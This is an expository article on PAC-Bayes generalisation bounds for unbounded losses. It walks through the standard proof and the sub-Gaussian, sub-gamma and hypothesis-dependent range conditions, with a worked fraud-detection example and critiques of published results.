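# PAC-Bayes bounds for unbounded losses

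## What a PAC-Bayes bound states and where it uses a bounded loss

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that limit a predictor's average loss on new data in terms of its loss on the data used to choose it. The predictor is randomised, meaning that the analyst spreads probability over many rules and draws one of them to make a prediction. The bound is the average loss on the data used to choose the predictor, plus a penalty that grows as the final distribution over rules (the "posterior") moves away from one the analyst wrote down beforehand (the "prior"). "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work on learning. "Bayes" refers to the terms "prior" and "posterior", although neither distribution has to come from Bayes' rule.

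John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published an early analysis of this kind in 1997, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. The bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) already allowed any prior on any space of concepts. These early results concerned classification, where the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Between 2003 and 2007, Olivier Catoni developed bounds with an adjustable parameter λ, including those in the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) starts from Catoni's technique because a single proof then covers almost all the variants. That proof also shows most clearly where an unbounded loss causes problems.

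### Risk, prior and posterior in a small example

Suppose a bank has four rules for deciding whether to block a card payment as fraudulent. The loss ℓ(h,z) is a nonnegative number that records how badly hypothesis h (here a rule) did on observation z (here a payment and whether it was fraudulent). For now, the loss is 1 when the rule is wrong and 0 when it is right. The bank tries all four rules on n = 1,000 past payments, which are independent draws from the same source as future ones. A rule's average loss on those payments is its empirical risk r(h), and the four values are 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.30. The risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new payment, which the bank cannot observe. The rule with the lowest empirical risk may have scored well partly by luck, and the effect of luck on the lowest score is likely to grow as the bank tries more rules.

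Before looking at the data the bank gives each rule probability 1/4. That is the prior P. Afterwards it puts 0.6 on the best rule and 0.4 on the runner-up, which is the posterior Q. The average empirical risk under Q is 0.108. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) = 0.6 ln 2.4 + 0.4 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.71.

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and infinite when Q puts weight on something that P ruled out. If the bank had put all its weight on one rule, the divergence would have been ln 4, about 1.39. The union bound, a simple way to account for a choice among M rules, adds up their M chances of failure and produces the same term, ln M. For this reason, van Erven (2014) presents PAC-Bayes as a continuous union bound in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*. With an integral in place of the sum, the divergence is also defined for infinitely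 many hypotheses, such as all possible values of a regression's coefficients.

### What the guarantee asserts

Take a loss that always lies between 0 and C. Fix the prior P, the error probability δ, the sample size n and a number λ > 0. Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the data, the following inequality holds for every posterior Q at once:

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + D/λ + λC²/(8n), where D = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ).

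E_Q denotes the average over hypotheses drawn from Q. The difference between the two averages, or the limit on it, is the gap.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, stress that the order of the bound's clauses matters. The analyst must fix the prior, δ, n and λ before seeing the data, but may choose the posterior afterwards in any way, including by searching for the Q that minimises the right-hand side. This minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, which weights each hypothesis in proportion to P(h)·exp(−λr(h)). The search does not weaken the guarantee, because whenever the bound holds for a sample, it holds for every posterior at once. The probability 1−δ refers to the draw of the sample, not to a degree of belief that a particular rule is good.

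The inequality limits an average over Q and leaves individual hypotheses free. If Q gives weight 0.01 to a rule that is always wrong, that rule adds only 0.01 to the average risk, and a bound of 0.15 can hold comfortably while the rule stays in the pool. A bank that draws one rule and then uses it for a year needs a different statement. Alquier proves one: for any fixed recipe for choosing Q, with probability at least 1−δ over the data and the draw of h together,

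R(h) ≤ r(h) + [ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(1/δ) ]/λ + λC²/(8n).

The bound for a single drawn hypothesis replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the density ratio at that hypothesis. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm. The original bound also applies to an analyst who averages the predictions instead of drawing one hypothesis, if the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is. The averaged prediction then has a risk no larger than the average risk, which the original bound covers.

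### The proof

*PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses through Supermartingales* (Haddouche and Guedj, 2022) describes the usual proof as a change of measure, then Markov's inequality, then control of an exponential moment.

The change-of-measure inequality holds for any function f of the hypothesis for which the averages exist:

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp f(h)].

To prove it, multiply P by exp f(h) and rescale the result to total probability 1, which gives a new distribution P_f. Writing out the definition yields KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f(h)] + ln E_P[exp f(h)], and a KL divergence is never negative. Now choose f(h) = λ(R(h) − r(h)):

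λ·E_Q[R(h) − r(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln X, where X = E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))].

Because X does not depend on the posterior Q, a single statement about X is enough for the bound to hold for every Q at once.

Markov's inequality supplies that statement. A nonnegative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its own expectation with probability at most δ. So, outside an event of probability δ, ln X is at most ln E[X] + ln(1/δ). The bank chose P without the data, so it may swap the average over P with the average over samples, written E_S. Dividing by λ gives

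E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + (1/λ)·( D + ln E_P E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))] ).

Up to this point the argument has used no limit on the loss. (Ville's inequality, an extension of Markov's to sequences, would make the result hold at all sample sizes simultaneously.)

What remains is the exponential moment, E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))], for a single hypothesis. Because the observations are independent, it factors into n terms, each the expectation of exp((λ/n)(R(h) − ℓ(h,z))). Hoeffding's lemma limits each term. For any random variable U confined to an interval of length C, and any t,

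E[exp(t(U − E[U]))] ≤ exp(t²C²/8).

The constant comes from a bound on the variance. The logarithm of the left-hand side, as a function of t, is the cumulant function of the centred variable. Its value and slope are both zero at t = 0. Its second derivative at t is the variance of U under a reweighted distribution on the same interval. This variance is at most C²/4, the maximum on an interval of length C, which is reached when a variable takes each endpoint with probability 1/2. Integrating twice therefore bounds the logarithm by t²C²/8. With t = λ/n and n factors, the exponential moment is at most exp(λ²C²/(8n)), and dividing the logarithm of this bound by λ gives the term λC²/(8n) in the PAC-Bayes bound.

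The proof needs a bounded loss only at this step. Alquier also notes this and adds that any other inequality of Hoeffding's type would work equally well, which is how light-tail conditions can replace boundedness. Haddouche and Guedj call the need to control an exponential moment a strong constraint and trace the field's classical assumptions to it.

An unbounded loss has no finite range C, but the exponential moment can still be finite. The exponent contains R − r, which is large when the loss on the sample is much lower than the true risk. If the loss is nonnegative, R − r is at most R, so the moment for a hypothesis h is at most exp(λR(h)). This limit is finite whenever the risk is, but it is not usable as it stands because it puts the unknown risk on both sides of the inequality. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) obtains a usable limit from the expected squared loss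 instead of the range.

### How the range enters the number

The two penalty terms pull λ in opposite directions. D/λ falls as λ grows, and λC²/(8n) rises. They are equal at λ = √(8nD)/C, and the gap there is

C·√( D/(2n) ).

For the bank, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, so D = 0.71 + 3.00 = 3.71. The best λ is about 172, which gives a gap of 0.043. If the bank chose λ = 172 in advance, then with 95% confidence the average risk under Q is at most 0.108 + 0.043 = 0.151. Alquier works through a similar case with 100 classifiers, 1,000 observations and a best empirical error of 0.26. The gap there is just under 0.062, and the bound is 0.322.

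The bank can also measure loss in dollars. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and the bank's system refuses any payment above $500, so C = 500. With the same n and D, the gap is 500 × 0.043, or about $21.50 per payment. This figure does not depend on the observed losses. The average cost on the 1,000 payments could be 80 cents, with no single loss above $60, and the gap would still be $21.50, because Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of C²/4 regardless of the data. The gap shrinks slowly as n grows. To reduce it to $1, the bank needs n = C²D/2, or about 464,000 payments. If the bank raises the payment limit to $5,000, it needs about 46 million. If it removes the limit, no C exists and the formula gives no number.

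### Choosing λ before the data

The best λ depends on D, D depends on the posterior, and the posterior depends on the data. But the proof applied Markov's inequality to X for one fixed value of λ. Each λ has its own X, and so its own set of samples, with probability up to δ, on which the bound can fail. If an analyst chooses λ after looking at the data, the bound can fail on a sample in any of these infinitely many sets, and the proof doesn't limit their combined probability.

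*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) identifies two published derivations, by Hellström and Durisi (2020) and by Guedj and Pujol (2021), that mistakenly optimised λ after seeing the data without accounting for that choice. Hellström and Durisi later repaired theirs with a different argument. This problem doesn't arise when, for example, there are 100 equally weighted classifiers and all the posterior weight is on one of them. D is then ln(100/δ) whichever classifier is chosen, so the analyst can compute the best λ beforehand.

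The ordinary remedy is a grid. The analyst lists L values of λ in advance, applies the bound to each with error probability δ/L, and afterwards uses whichever value gives the smallest result. The total error probability is still at most δ, and the cost is an extra ln L inside D. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) takes this course, and explains that gradient descent on λ would turn a constant into a random variable. The spacing of the grid matters. All the whole numbers from 1 to n cost ln n. The powers of e in the same range cost only about ln ln n, although the nearest available value may then miss the best one by some distance. The bank's figures show the size of these effects:

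| Treatment of λ (C = 1, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05) | Gap |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance at 10 | 0.372 |
| Fixed in advance at 100 | 0.050 |
| Fixed in advance at 1,000 | 0.129 |
| 172, the best value in hindsight | 0.043 |
| Best of the 7 powers of e from 1 to 1,000 | 0.057 |
| Best of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 0.073 |
| McAllester's bound, which has no λ | 0.061 |

A good guess for λ gives a tighter bound here than any of the grids, but a bad guess gives a much looser one. Alquier points out that λ also determines the Gibbs posterior, so a poor value harms the predictions from that posterior as well as the bound.

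The last row of the table uses a square-root bound for losses in [0,1], with a constant due to Andreas Maurer, in which ln((2+√(2n))/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive parameter-free bounds differently, by dividing the possible samples into slices by the size of the KL divergence, finding the best λ for each slice without using the data, and applying a union bound over the slices. In one version, the drawback is that 1.1·KL(Q‖P) + ln(10eπ²/δ) replaces D, which gives a gap of 0.068 for the bank. A practical advantage of the method is that it doesn't require designing a grid for each new problem.

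A grid of λ values is harder to choose when the loss has no known range. Because λ multiplies the loss, its sensible values depend on the units. When the bank counts dollars with C = 500, the best λ falls from 172 to 0.34, and a grid that starts at 1 misses it. For bounded losses, van Erven uses the range to decide where the grid should start, since the best λ is never much below √(8n)/C, and remarks that he knows of no general procedure for finding that lower end. Boundedness therefore helps in choosing the grid as well as in the proof. Someone with an unbounded loss needs other prior knowledge of its scale to place the grid.

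### Losses without a ceiling

Many common losses have no upper limit. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) for regression, and cross-entropy for classification. Cross-entropy is a form of log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It goes to infinity as that probability goes to zero, and *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) describes log loss as inadmissible in PAC-Bayes bounds for this reason. Monetary cost is also unbounded unless a contract, cap or insurance policy limits it. Some of these losses are bounded in restricted settings. For example, squared error is bounded if both the predictions and the outcomes are.

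Removing the upper limit on the loss also changes which bounds count as useless. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is true but uninformative. For a loss in [0,1], the risk cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Alquier illustrates this with a small neural network that has 1,000,100 weights, each +1 or −1, and classifies 10,000 training images without error. The formula gives a bound of about 5.9 on the error rate (the tutorial prints 13.58, which does not match its own formula). With a million images, the bound would be 0.59. That is below 1, but a coin toss does better on a two-way classification, so a bound below 1 is a lenient standard even when the loss is bounded.

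With an unbounded loss, every finite bound excludes some values, so there is no mechanical test of whether a bound is informative. The bound's size also means little by itself because it depends on the units. If the bank counts in cents, its bound becomes a hundred times larger and its position is unchanged. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues set aside samples on which the KL divergence exceeds n, since the gap then no longer shrinks as data accumulate, but they allow that the bound's particular value could still be needed in some regression problems.

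Whether a bound for an unbounded loss is vacuous has to depend on the decision it informs. It is vacuous when it lies above the level of risk that would change what someone does. Suppose the bank earns $2 on each payment. An average observed cost of 80 cents plus a gap of $21.50 gives a bound of $22.30. This is far below the $500 ceiling, so the bound is informative by the mechanical test, but it doesn't show whether the bank makes or loses money with these rules. A lender that earns $40 on each transaction could conclude from the same bound, with 95% confidence, that its rules make money on average.

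## Assuming light tails: sub-Gaussian, sub-gamma and cumulant bounds

One way to do without a bounded loss is to stop the standard proof a step early. Before Hoeffding's lemma enters, the argument has already shown that, with probability at least 1−δ and for every posterior Q at once,

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + ( D + Ψ(λ) )/λ, where Ψ(λ) = ln E_P E_S[exp(λ(R(h) − r(h)))].

Pierre Alquier, James Ridgway and Nicolas Chopin use this form in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (2016). They keep the exponential moment in the bound as an explicit term, Ψ, and assume an upper limit on it. Ψ depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so an analyst cannot compute it. Limiting Ψ amounts to an assumption about how often a rule's average loss on a sample falls far below its risk.

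### Sub-Gaussian losses

Suppose that for every hypothesis h and every t > 0,

E[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,z)))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2).

A Gaussian loss with variance σ² satisfies this condition with equality. Any loss that satisfies it is sub-Gaussian in the lower tail, which is the relevant one because the bound can fail only when the losses in the sample are unusually low. The variance proxy σ² is never smaller than the variance, and under the usual two-sided definition, which also covers negative t, a rare large loss can make it far larger than the variance.

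The rest follows the bounded case. With n independent observations and t = λ/n, the exponential moment for each hypothesis is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). Averaging over the prior leaves that limit unchanged, so the gap is at most D/λ + λσ²/(2n). The two terms are equal at λ = √(2nD)/σ, which gives

gap = √(2σ²D/n).

Setting σ = C/2 recovers the bound for a loss with range C.

In the previous section, the bank capped payments at $500, which amounts to σ = $250. With D = 3.71 and n = 1,000, the gap was $21.50. If the bank drops the cap and instead assumes that σ is $20, the gap falls to $1.72, and reducing it to $1 takes about 3,000 payments instead of 464,000. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, since the data are the same in both calculations.

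### Sub-gamma losses

The sub-gamma condition is weaker. It requires a limit only for t below 1/c:

ln E[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,z)))] ≤ t²s²/(2(1 − ct)).

Near t = 0, the sub-gamma condition is close to the sub-Gaussian condition with s² in place of σ². Its upper bound goes to infinity as t approaches 1/c, so it allows heavier tails. The scale c has the same units as the loss.

With t = λ/n, the gap is at most D/(nt) + ts²/(2(1 − ct)). A substitution makes the best t easy to find. Let u = t/(1 − ct), so that 1/t = 1/u + c. The gap becomes D/(nu) + us²/2 + cD/n, and only the first two terms depend on u. They are smallest together at u = √(2D/n)/s, which gives

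gap = √(2s²D/n) + cD/n.

The extra term shrinks like 1/n, faster than the square-root term, but it can be the larger of the two in small samples. If the bank has s = $20 and c = $1,000, the gap on 1,000 payments is $1.72 + $3.71 = $5.43. The two terms are equal at about 4,600 payments.

### Log loss and the Bayesian marginal likelihood

The sub-gamma bound came from an attempt to connect PAC-Bayes to ordinary Bayesian inference. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) studies log loss, −ln p(y|x,θ), where p is the probability or density that a model with parameters θ assigns to the outcome. This loss has no upper limit, and it can be negative when the outcome is continuous, because a density can exceed 1.

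The connection depends on setting λ = n. The total log loss on the sample, n·r(θ), is then minus the log-likelihood, and the Gibbs posterior, proportional to P(θ)·exp(−n·r(θ)), is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. Call it Q*. Its normalising constant is Z = E_P[exp(−n·r(θ))], which Bayesians call the marginal likelihood or evidence: the likelihood of the whole data set averaged over the prior. The identity behind the change-of-measure inequality gives

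n·E_Q[r(θ)] + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z.

The left side is what an analyst minimises when choosing Q to tighten the bound at λ = n. The right side is smallest at Q = Q*, where it equals −ln Z. The bound for the Bayesian posterior is therefore

E_{Q*}[R(θ)] ≤ −(1/n)·ln(Zδ) + s²/(2(1 − c)),

where the last term is the sub-gamma limit at t = 1, which requires c < 1.

The bound falls as the marginal likelihood rises, so among L candidate models, each given error probability δ/L, the one with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound, provided the same constants s² and c cover all the models. Averaging over the models gives a bound at least as low as selecting one, because the sum of their marginal likelihoods replaces the largest. Germain and colleagues illustrate selection with a textbook example, fitting polynomials of degree 1 to 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term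 rises with every added degree, while the empirical risk drops sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards. Degree 3 has the highest marginal likelihood, and the risk on 1,000 test points tends to rise from degree 4 onwards.

The two rankings could differ if the models don't share the same constants. In the linear regression that Germain and colleagues analyse, their formula for s² grows with the number of weights, so giving each model its own constant would add a further penalty on large models.

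### A term that more data does not shrink

The term s²/(2(1 − c)) does not depend on n, so at λ = n the bound does not converge to the risk as n grows. How much this matters depends on the size of the term, for which the regression experiment gives numbers.

The data are synthetic. Each observation has 20 standard Gaussian inputs, and the outcome is a linear function of them, with a true weight vector of length 1/2, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/9. The prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/100, and the model assumes a noise variance of 2. The resulting constants are s² ≈ 0.28 and c ≈ 0.005. For samples from 10 to 1,000,000 observations, Germain and colleagues compare their bound with bounds for bounded losses, which they compute after cropping the loss to the interval from 1 to 4. The sub-gamma bound is the tightest throughout. The cropped version with λ = n lies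 between 5.8 and 6.4, mostly because of a fixed term of 4.5. (They apply Hoeffding's lemma with a range twice as wide as necessary, and the correct range would cut that term to about 1.1.)

The comparison makes the sub-gamma bound look better than it is. The lowest risk that any weights can achieve here is 1.293, and the fixed term adds 0.141, so even with unlimited data the bound tends to 1.434. This is higher than 1.406, the average risk of weights drawn from the prior without using the data, so the bound cannot show that learning helped.

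To bound the exponential moment, Germain and colleagues drop the sample's squared errors from the exponent, which is valid because they are nonnegative, and average exp(t·R) over the prior. The result is essentially the prior's average squared error, on the scale of the log loss. The scale c depends only on the spread of the prior and the inputs, not on the noise.

The gap can vanish if λ grows more slowly than n. For a sub-Gaussian loss, λ = √n gives a gap of (D + σ²/2)/√n, which goes to zero. Germain and colleagues show the same convergence for bounded losses, although in their experiment the guarantee is good only with about 100,000 observations or more. With λ = √n, the ordinary Bayesian posterior no longer minimises the bound. The Gibbs posterior that does minimise it gives 10,000 observations the weight that Bayes' rule would give 100.

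In the regression example, setting λ = √n does not help by itself. Because s² is proportional to 1/t, the constant 0.28 is valid only at t = 1. As t falls, s² rises, and the term contributes about 0.14 at every λ.

The proof has a second problem. Germain and colleagues define a sub-gamma loss by averaging over both the prior and the observations, so their condition limits E_P E_z[exp(tV)], where V = R(h) − ℓ(h,z). With n observations, the bound needs a limit on E_P[(E_z[exp(tV)])ⁿ]. Their proof replaces this with the n-th power of the prior average, which is never larger. This step is valid if the constants hold for each hypothesis separately, but here they don't. The true exponential moment is infinite once λ reaches 1/c = 200, so the theorem gives no finite bound for 200 or more observations when λ = n, or for 40,000 or more when λ = √n. The published values may still lie above the true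 risk, but the proof does not establish this.

Keeping the sample's errors in the exponent repairs much of this. For fixed weights w with squared-error risk v, each error in this model is Gaussian with variance v, and a direct calculation gives

E_S[exp(λ(R − r))] = exp(λv)·(1 + 2λv/n)^(−n/2) ≤ exp(λ²v²/n).

For each w, this is a sub-Gaussian bound with proxy 2v². If the prior covers only a bounded set of weights, on which v ≤ V, the contribution to the gap at λ = √n is at most V²/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva et al., 2020) uses an exact calculation of this kind to obtain a tighter bound that converges to the risk for a well-chosen λ, and extends it to some dependent data, such as time series.

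A λ proportional to n can work under a different light-tail condition. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) assumes that the excess loss, a hypothesis's loss minus that of the best hypothesis, has a variance proxy of at most L times the excess risk, for t in a limited range around zero. The penalty is then a fraction of the left side of the inequality, so one can subtract it from both sides. The remaining terms shrink like (ln n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

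For squared error with sub-Gaussian noise of proxy σ² and predictions confined to [−B, B], Wang and Yang obtain L = 32B² + 4σ². This allows the noise to be unbounded, but the constants are large. With B = σ = 1, L is 36, and the best choice of t multiplies the bracketed terms of their bound by 144/n. At 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the confidence term alone adds 0.53 to the bound on excess risk, compared with a noise variance of at most 1. Their explicit rate includes an unspecified constant, so it describes how fast the risk falls but doesn't give a numerical bound.

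### The general cumulant bound

The sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma results are cases of a theorem by Pradeep Banerjee and Guido Montúfar (2021), which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues restate in slightly extended form. Let ψ be a convex, smooth function whose value and slope are zero at t = 0, and suppose that ln E[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,z)))] ≤ ψ(t) for every hypothesis and every t from 0 up to some b. For a λ fixed in advance, the gap is at most (D/n + ψ(t))/t, with t = λ/n. Minimising over t gives the best gap for each assumption:

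| Assumption | ψ(t) | Gap at the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Range C | t²C²/8 | C√(D/(2n)) |
| Sub-Gaussian | t²σ²/2 | √(2σ²D/n) |
| Sub-gamma | t²s²/(2(1 − ct)), for t < 1/c | √(2s²D/n) + cD/n |
| Sub-exponential | t²σ²/2, for t < 1/c only | √(2σ²D/n) if D/n ≤ σ²/(2c²), otherwise cD/n + σ²/(2c) |

In the sub-exponential case, the best t may lie beyond 1/c, the edge of the allowed range, and t then has to be set to 1/c. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give (c + 1)D/n for this case, which can be too small when c exceeds 1. The safe simplification is 2cD/n.

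### Choosing λ afterwards

The last column of the table is not yet proved for a posterior chosen from the data, because the best λ depends on that posterior. The two flawed sub-Gaussian derivations mentioned earlier set λ = √(2nD)/σ anyway, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit Banerjee and Montúfar with pointing out this error. Hellström and Durisi's later repair uses properties that only sub-Gaussian variables have, so it does not extend to the other rows of the table.

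The technique of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues does extend to them. It works as follows:

1. Sort the possible outcomes into n slices by the size of the KL divergence. In slice k, KL(Q‖P) lies between k−1 and k.
2. Within slice k, replace KL(Q‖P) by its upper limit k. The bound's penalty is then (k + ln(1/δ′))/λ + nψ(λ/n)/λ, where δ′ is the error probability for one slice. Nothing in this expression depends on the data, so the analyst can find the best λ for the slice in advance.
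3. The bound at each of these n values of λ fails with probability at most δ′. With δ′ = δ/n, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.
4. After seeing the data, look up the slice. Because k is less than KL(Q‖P) + 1, replacing k by KL(Q‖P) + 1 gives a bound that no longer mentions the slices.

The result has the same form as the bounds in the table, with KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ) in place of D. Choosing λ afterwards therefore adds 1 + ln n to the penalty. For a sub-Gaussian loss, the gap is at most √(2σ²(KL(Q‖P) + ln(en/δ))/n). The bound gives no guarantee when KL(Q‖P) exceeds n.

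A variant covers every value of the KL divergence. It uses infinitely many slices and gives slice k the error probability 6δ/(π²k²), and these probabilities add up to δ. The quantity that replaces D is then KL(Q‖P) + ln(eπ²(KL(Q‖P) + 1)²/(6δ)), with no dependence on n. Bounding the logarithm by a straight line gives the simpler version quoted in the previous section. Another option is to let the slices grow geometrically. That reduces the cost of the union bound to ln(2 + ln n) but multiplies the KL divergence by e. The table gives the gaps for the bank when σ = $20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, first for its actual posterior and then for one much further from the prior:

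| Treatment of λ | KL = 0.71 | KL = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best λ, if known in advance | $1.72 | $9.08 |
| n equal slices | $3.05 | $9.42 |
| Infinitely many slices | $2.24 | $9.54 |
| Infinitely many slices, simplified | $2.74 | $9.74 |
| Geometric slices | $2.51 | $14.89 |

The logarithmic term is a large share of the penalty when the posterior stays close to the prior. But at a KL divergence of 100, which a model with many parameters easily reaches, equal slices add less than 4%.

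The sliced bound also helps in choosing the posterior. An analyst can convert it back into one that holds for all λ simultaneously, with the same logarithmic penalty. The posterior that minimises this new bound is still a Gibbs posterior, and the analyst can now tune its λ on the data.

### An exponential moment on an interval

A bound needs its moment condition only at the values of λ the analyst might use. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, exploit this for neural networks trained with cross-entropy. They require

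E_P E_z[exp(t(R(h) − ℓ(h,z)))] ≤ exp(t²K)

only for t = λ/n in an interval [t₁, t₂]. The constant K plays the part of σ²/2, and their gap is D/(tn) + tK. Excluding values of t near zero can make K smaller. They also let K depend on the variance of the prior, because networks with widely scattered random weights have more erratic losses.

If the loss is nonnegative and t₁ > 0, some K exists for any single hypothesis with finite risk, and for a whole prior if the risks of all its hypotheses share a finite upper bound. For a single hypothesis, the simplest such constant is K = R/t₁, but tK is then at least R, so the right-hand side of the bound is never below the risk it is meant to limit. A useful K has to be much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues estimate one before training starts. They draw network weights from a prior centred on the random initial weights and compute the losses on the training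 data. They repeat this over a grid of prior variances and interpolate between the results.

Training then has two stages. The first minimises the bound over the mean and variance of the posterior, the variance of the prior, and t. An optional second stage, used when the first has not fully fitted the training data, keeps the noise level fixed and minimises only the training loss. Prediction uses the posterior mean as a single deterministic network.

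The main comparison uses convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The figures are test accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Best of four methods for bounded losses | Sub-Gaussian bound | Cumulant bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 layers | 83.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 13 layers | 85.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 15 layers | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 87.6 |

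On the 9-layer network, the sub-Gaussian and cumulant bounds were 5.17 and 5.08 and barely fell during training. Their larger constants require a smaller t, which increases the weight on the KL term and keeps the posterior near its random starting point. For comparison, the untrained network's test loss was 2.30, about the same as guessing uniformly among ten classes.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their method with conventional training on five larger networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. On CIFAR10, the version with a separate prior variance for each layer comes within one percentage point of the accuracy of tuned stochastic gradient descent on all five. On CIFAR100, its accuracy ranges from 2.2 points lower to 4.9 points higher. They tune the conventional baselines on the test set, which favours the baselines. Their method is also less sensitive to batch size. Raising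 the batch size from 128 to 2,048 changes its accuracy by at most 0.3 points on two networks, while stochastic gradient descent loses 2.5 to 6.8 points.

These results support using the bound as a training objective, but they do not certify the risk. One reason is that K is estimated. An underestimate makes the bound too low, and Zhang and colleagues do not allow for error in the estimate. Rare draws with extreme losses can dominate an exponential moment, so a finite simulation can easily miss much of it. A valid certificate would need an upper confidence limit on K, which would use part of δ and require its own assumption about the tail. Zhang and colleagues prove a correction for tuning the prior's variance on the training data, but it treats K as known. The second training stage also does not use the bound, and the bound covers a randomised network, whereas they test a deterministic one.

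Even an exact K would not guarantee the bound, because the condition averages over the prior for a single observation, as in the regression theorem above. For example, suppose every rule has a constant loss except one, whose loss is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 5, and whose prior probability is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. For t between 0.5 and 1, the condition holds with K = 0.05. If the posterior puts all its mass on the Gaussian rule, the KL divergence is 15.5, and with n = 100, δ = 0.05 and t = 1 the formula gives a gap of 0.235. The difference between the rule's risk and its empirical risk has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it exceeds 0.235 about 32% of the time, rather than the permitted 5%. The guarantee would be restored by a constant that holds for every hypothesis, or by one that limits the prior average of the n-th power.

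### Who supplies the constants

The analyst has to supply σ², s² and c from outside the sample, because none of these theorems provides them. Germain and colleagues could compute their constants because they had generated the data and knew the true weights and the noise variance. Wang and Yang need an assumed noise level and a cap on predictions. In an application, the constants might come from the physics of a measuring instrument, the terms of a contract or long experience with similar data.

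If the assumed σ is too large, the bound still holds but is looser, since the gap grows in proportion to σ. If it is too small, the bound may fail more often than stated, and the calculation won't reveal the error. For example, suppose a single rule is chosen without looking at the data, and the gap is computed for a 5% chance of failure. If the true σ² is twice the assumed value, the sub-Gaussian argument guarantees only a failure rate of at most 22%, and if it is four times the assumed value, at most 47%.

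Underestimating c can do more damage, because λ/n may fall where the exponential moment is infinite, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee at any confidence level. The constants must also hold for every hypothesis the prior allows, including ones the data would quickly rule out. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the weights, no finite σ² works for all weights, because the proxy 2v² grows without limit as the weights move away from the true ones.

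## Letting the range of the loss depend on the hypothesis

A loss that is unbounded over the whole set of hypotheses may still be bounded for each one. Suppose the bank removes its payment limit, but each of its rules blocks every payment above its own threshold. A rule with a $200 threshold cannot lose more than $200 on a payment, provided that blocking a genuine payment costs less than that. If the thresholds can be arbitrarily high, no single limit on the loss holds for all the rules.

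*PAC-Bayes unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2020) introduced the hypothesis-dependent range condition, or HYPE. A nonnegative loss satisfies the condition if there is a positive function K such that ℓ(h,z) ≤ K(h) for every hypothesis h and every possible observation z. K cannot depend on the data, but it can be unbounded across hypotheses.

### The theorem and its constant

Fix λ in advance. Under the HYPE condition, with probability at least 1−δ and for every posterior Q at once,

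E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[r(h)] + D/λ + (1/λ) ln E_P[exp(λ²K(h)²/(2n))].

Haddouche and colleagues write λ as n^α, so α = 1/2 means λ = √n. Their proof bounds the exponential moment of the whole sample for each hypothesis before averaging over the prior. This order avoids the flaw in Germain and colleagues' regression theorem.

The 2020 proof uses self-bounding functions, a class of functions of a sample that change in a controlled way when one drops an observation. For a fixed h, let Z be the sum over the sample of 1 − ℓ(h,z)/K(h), the unused fraction of the range. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so dropping an observation lowers Z by at most 1, and the n possible reductions add up to Z itself. Since Z is at most n, they also add up to at most Z/3 + 2n/3. A theorem by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2009) then gives, for every u ≥ 0,

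ln E[exp(u(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ (E[Z]/3 + 2n/3)·u²/2 ≤ nu²/2.

Because R − r equals K(h)(Z − E[Z])/n, setting u = λK(h)/n produces the exponent λ²K(h)²/(2n).

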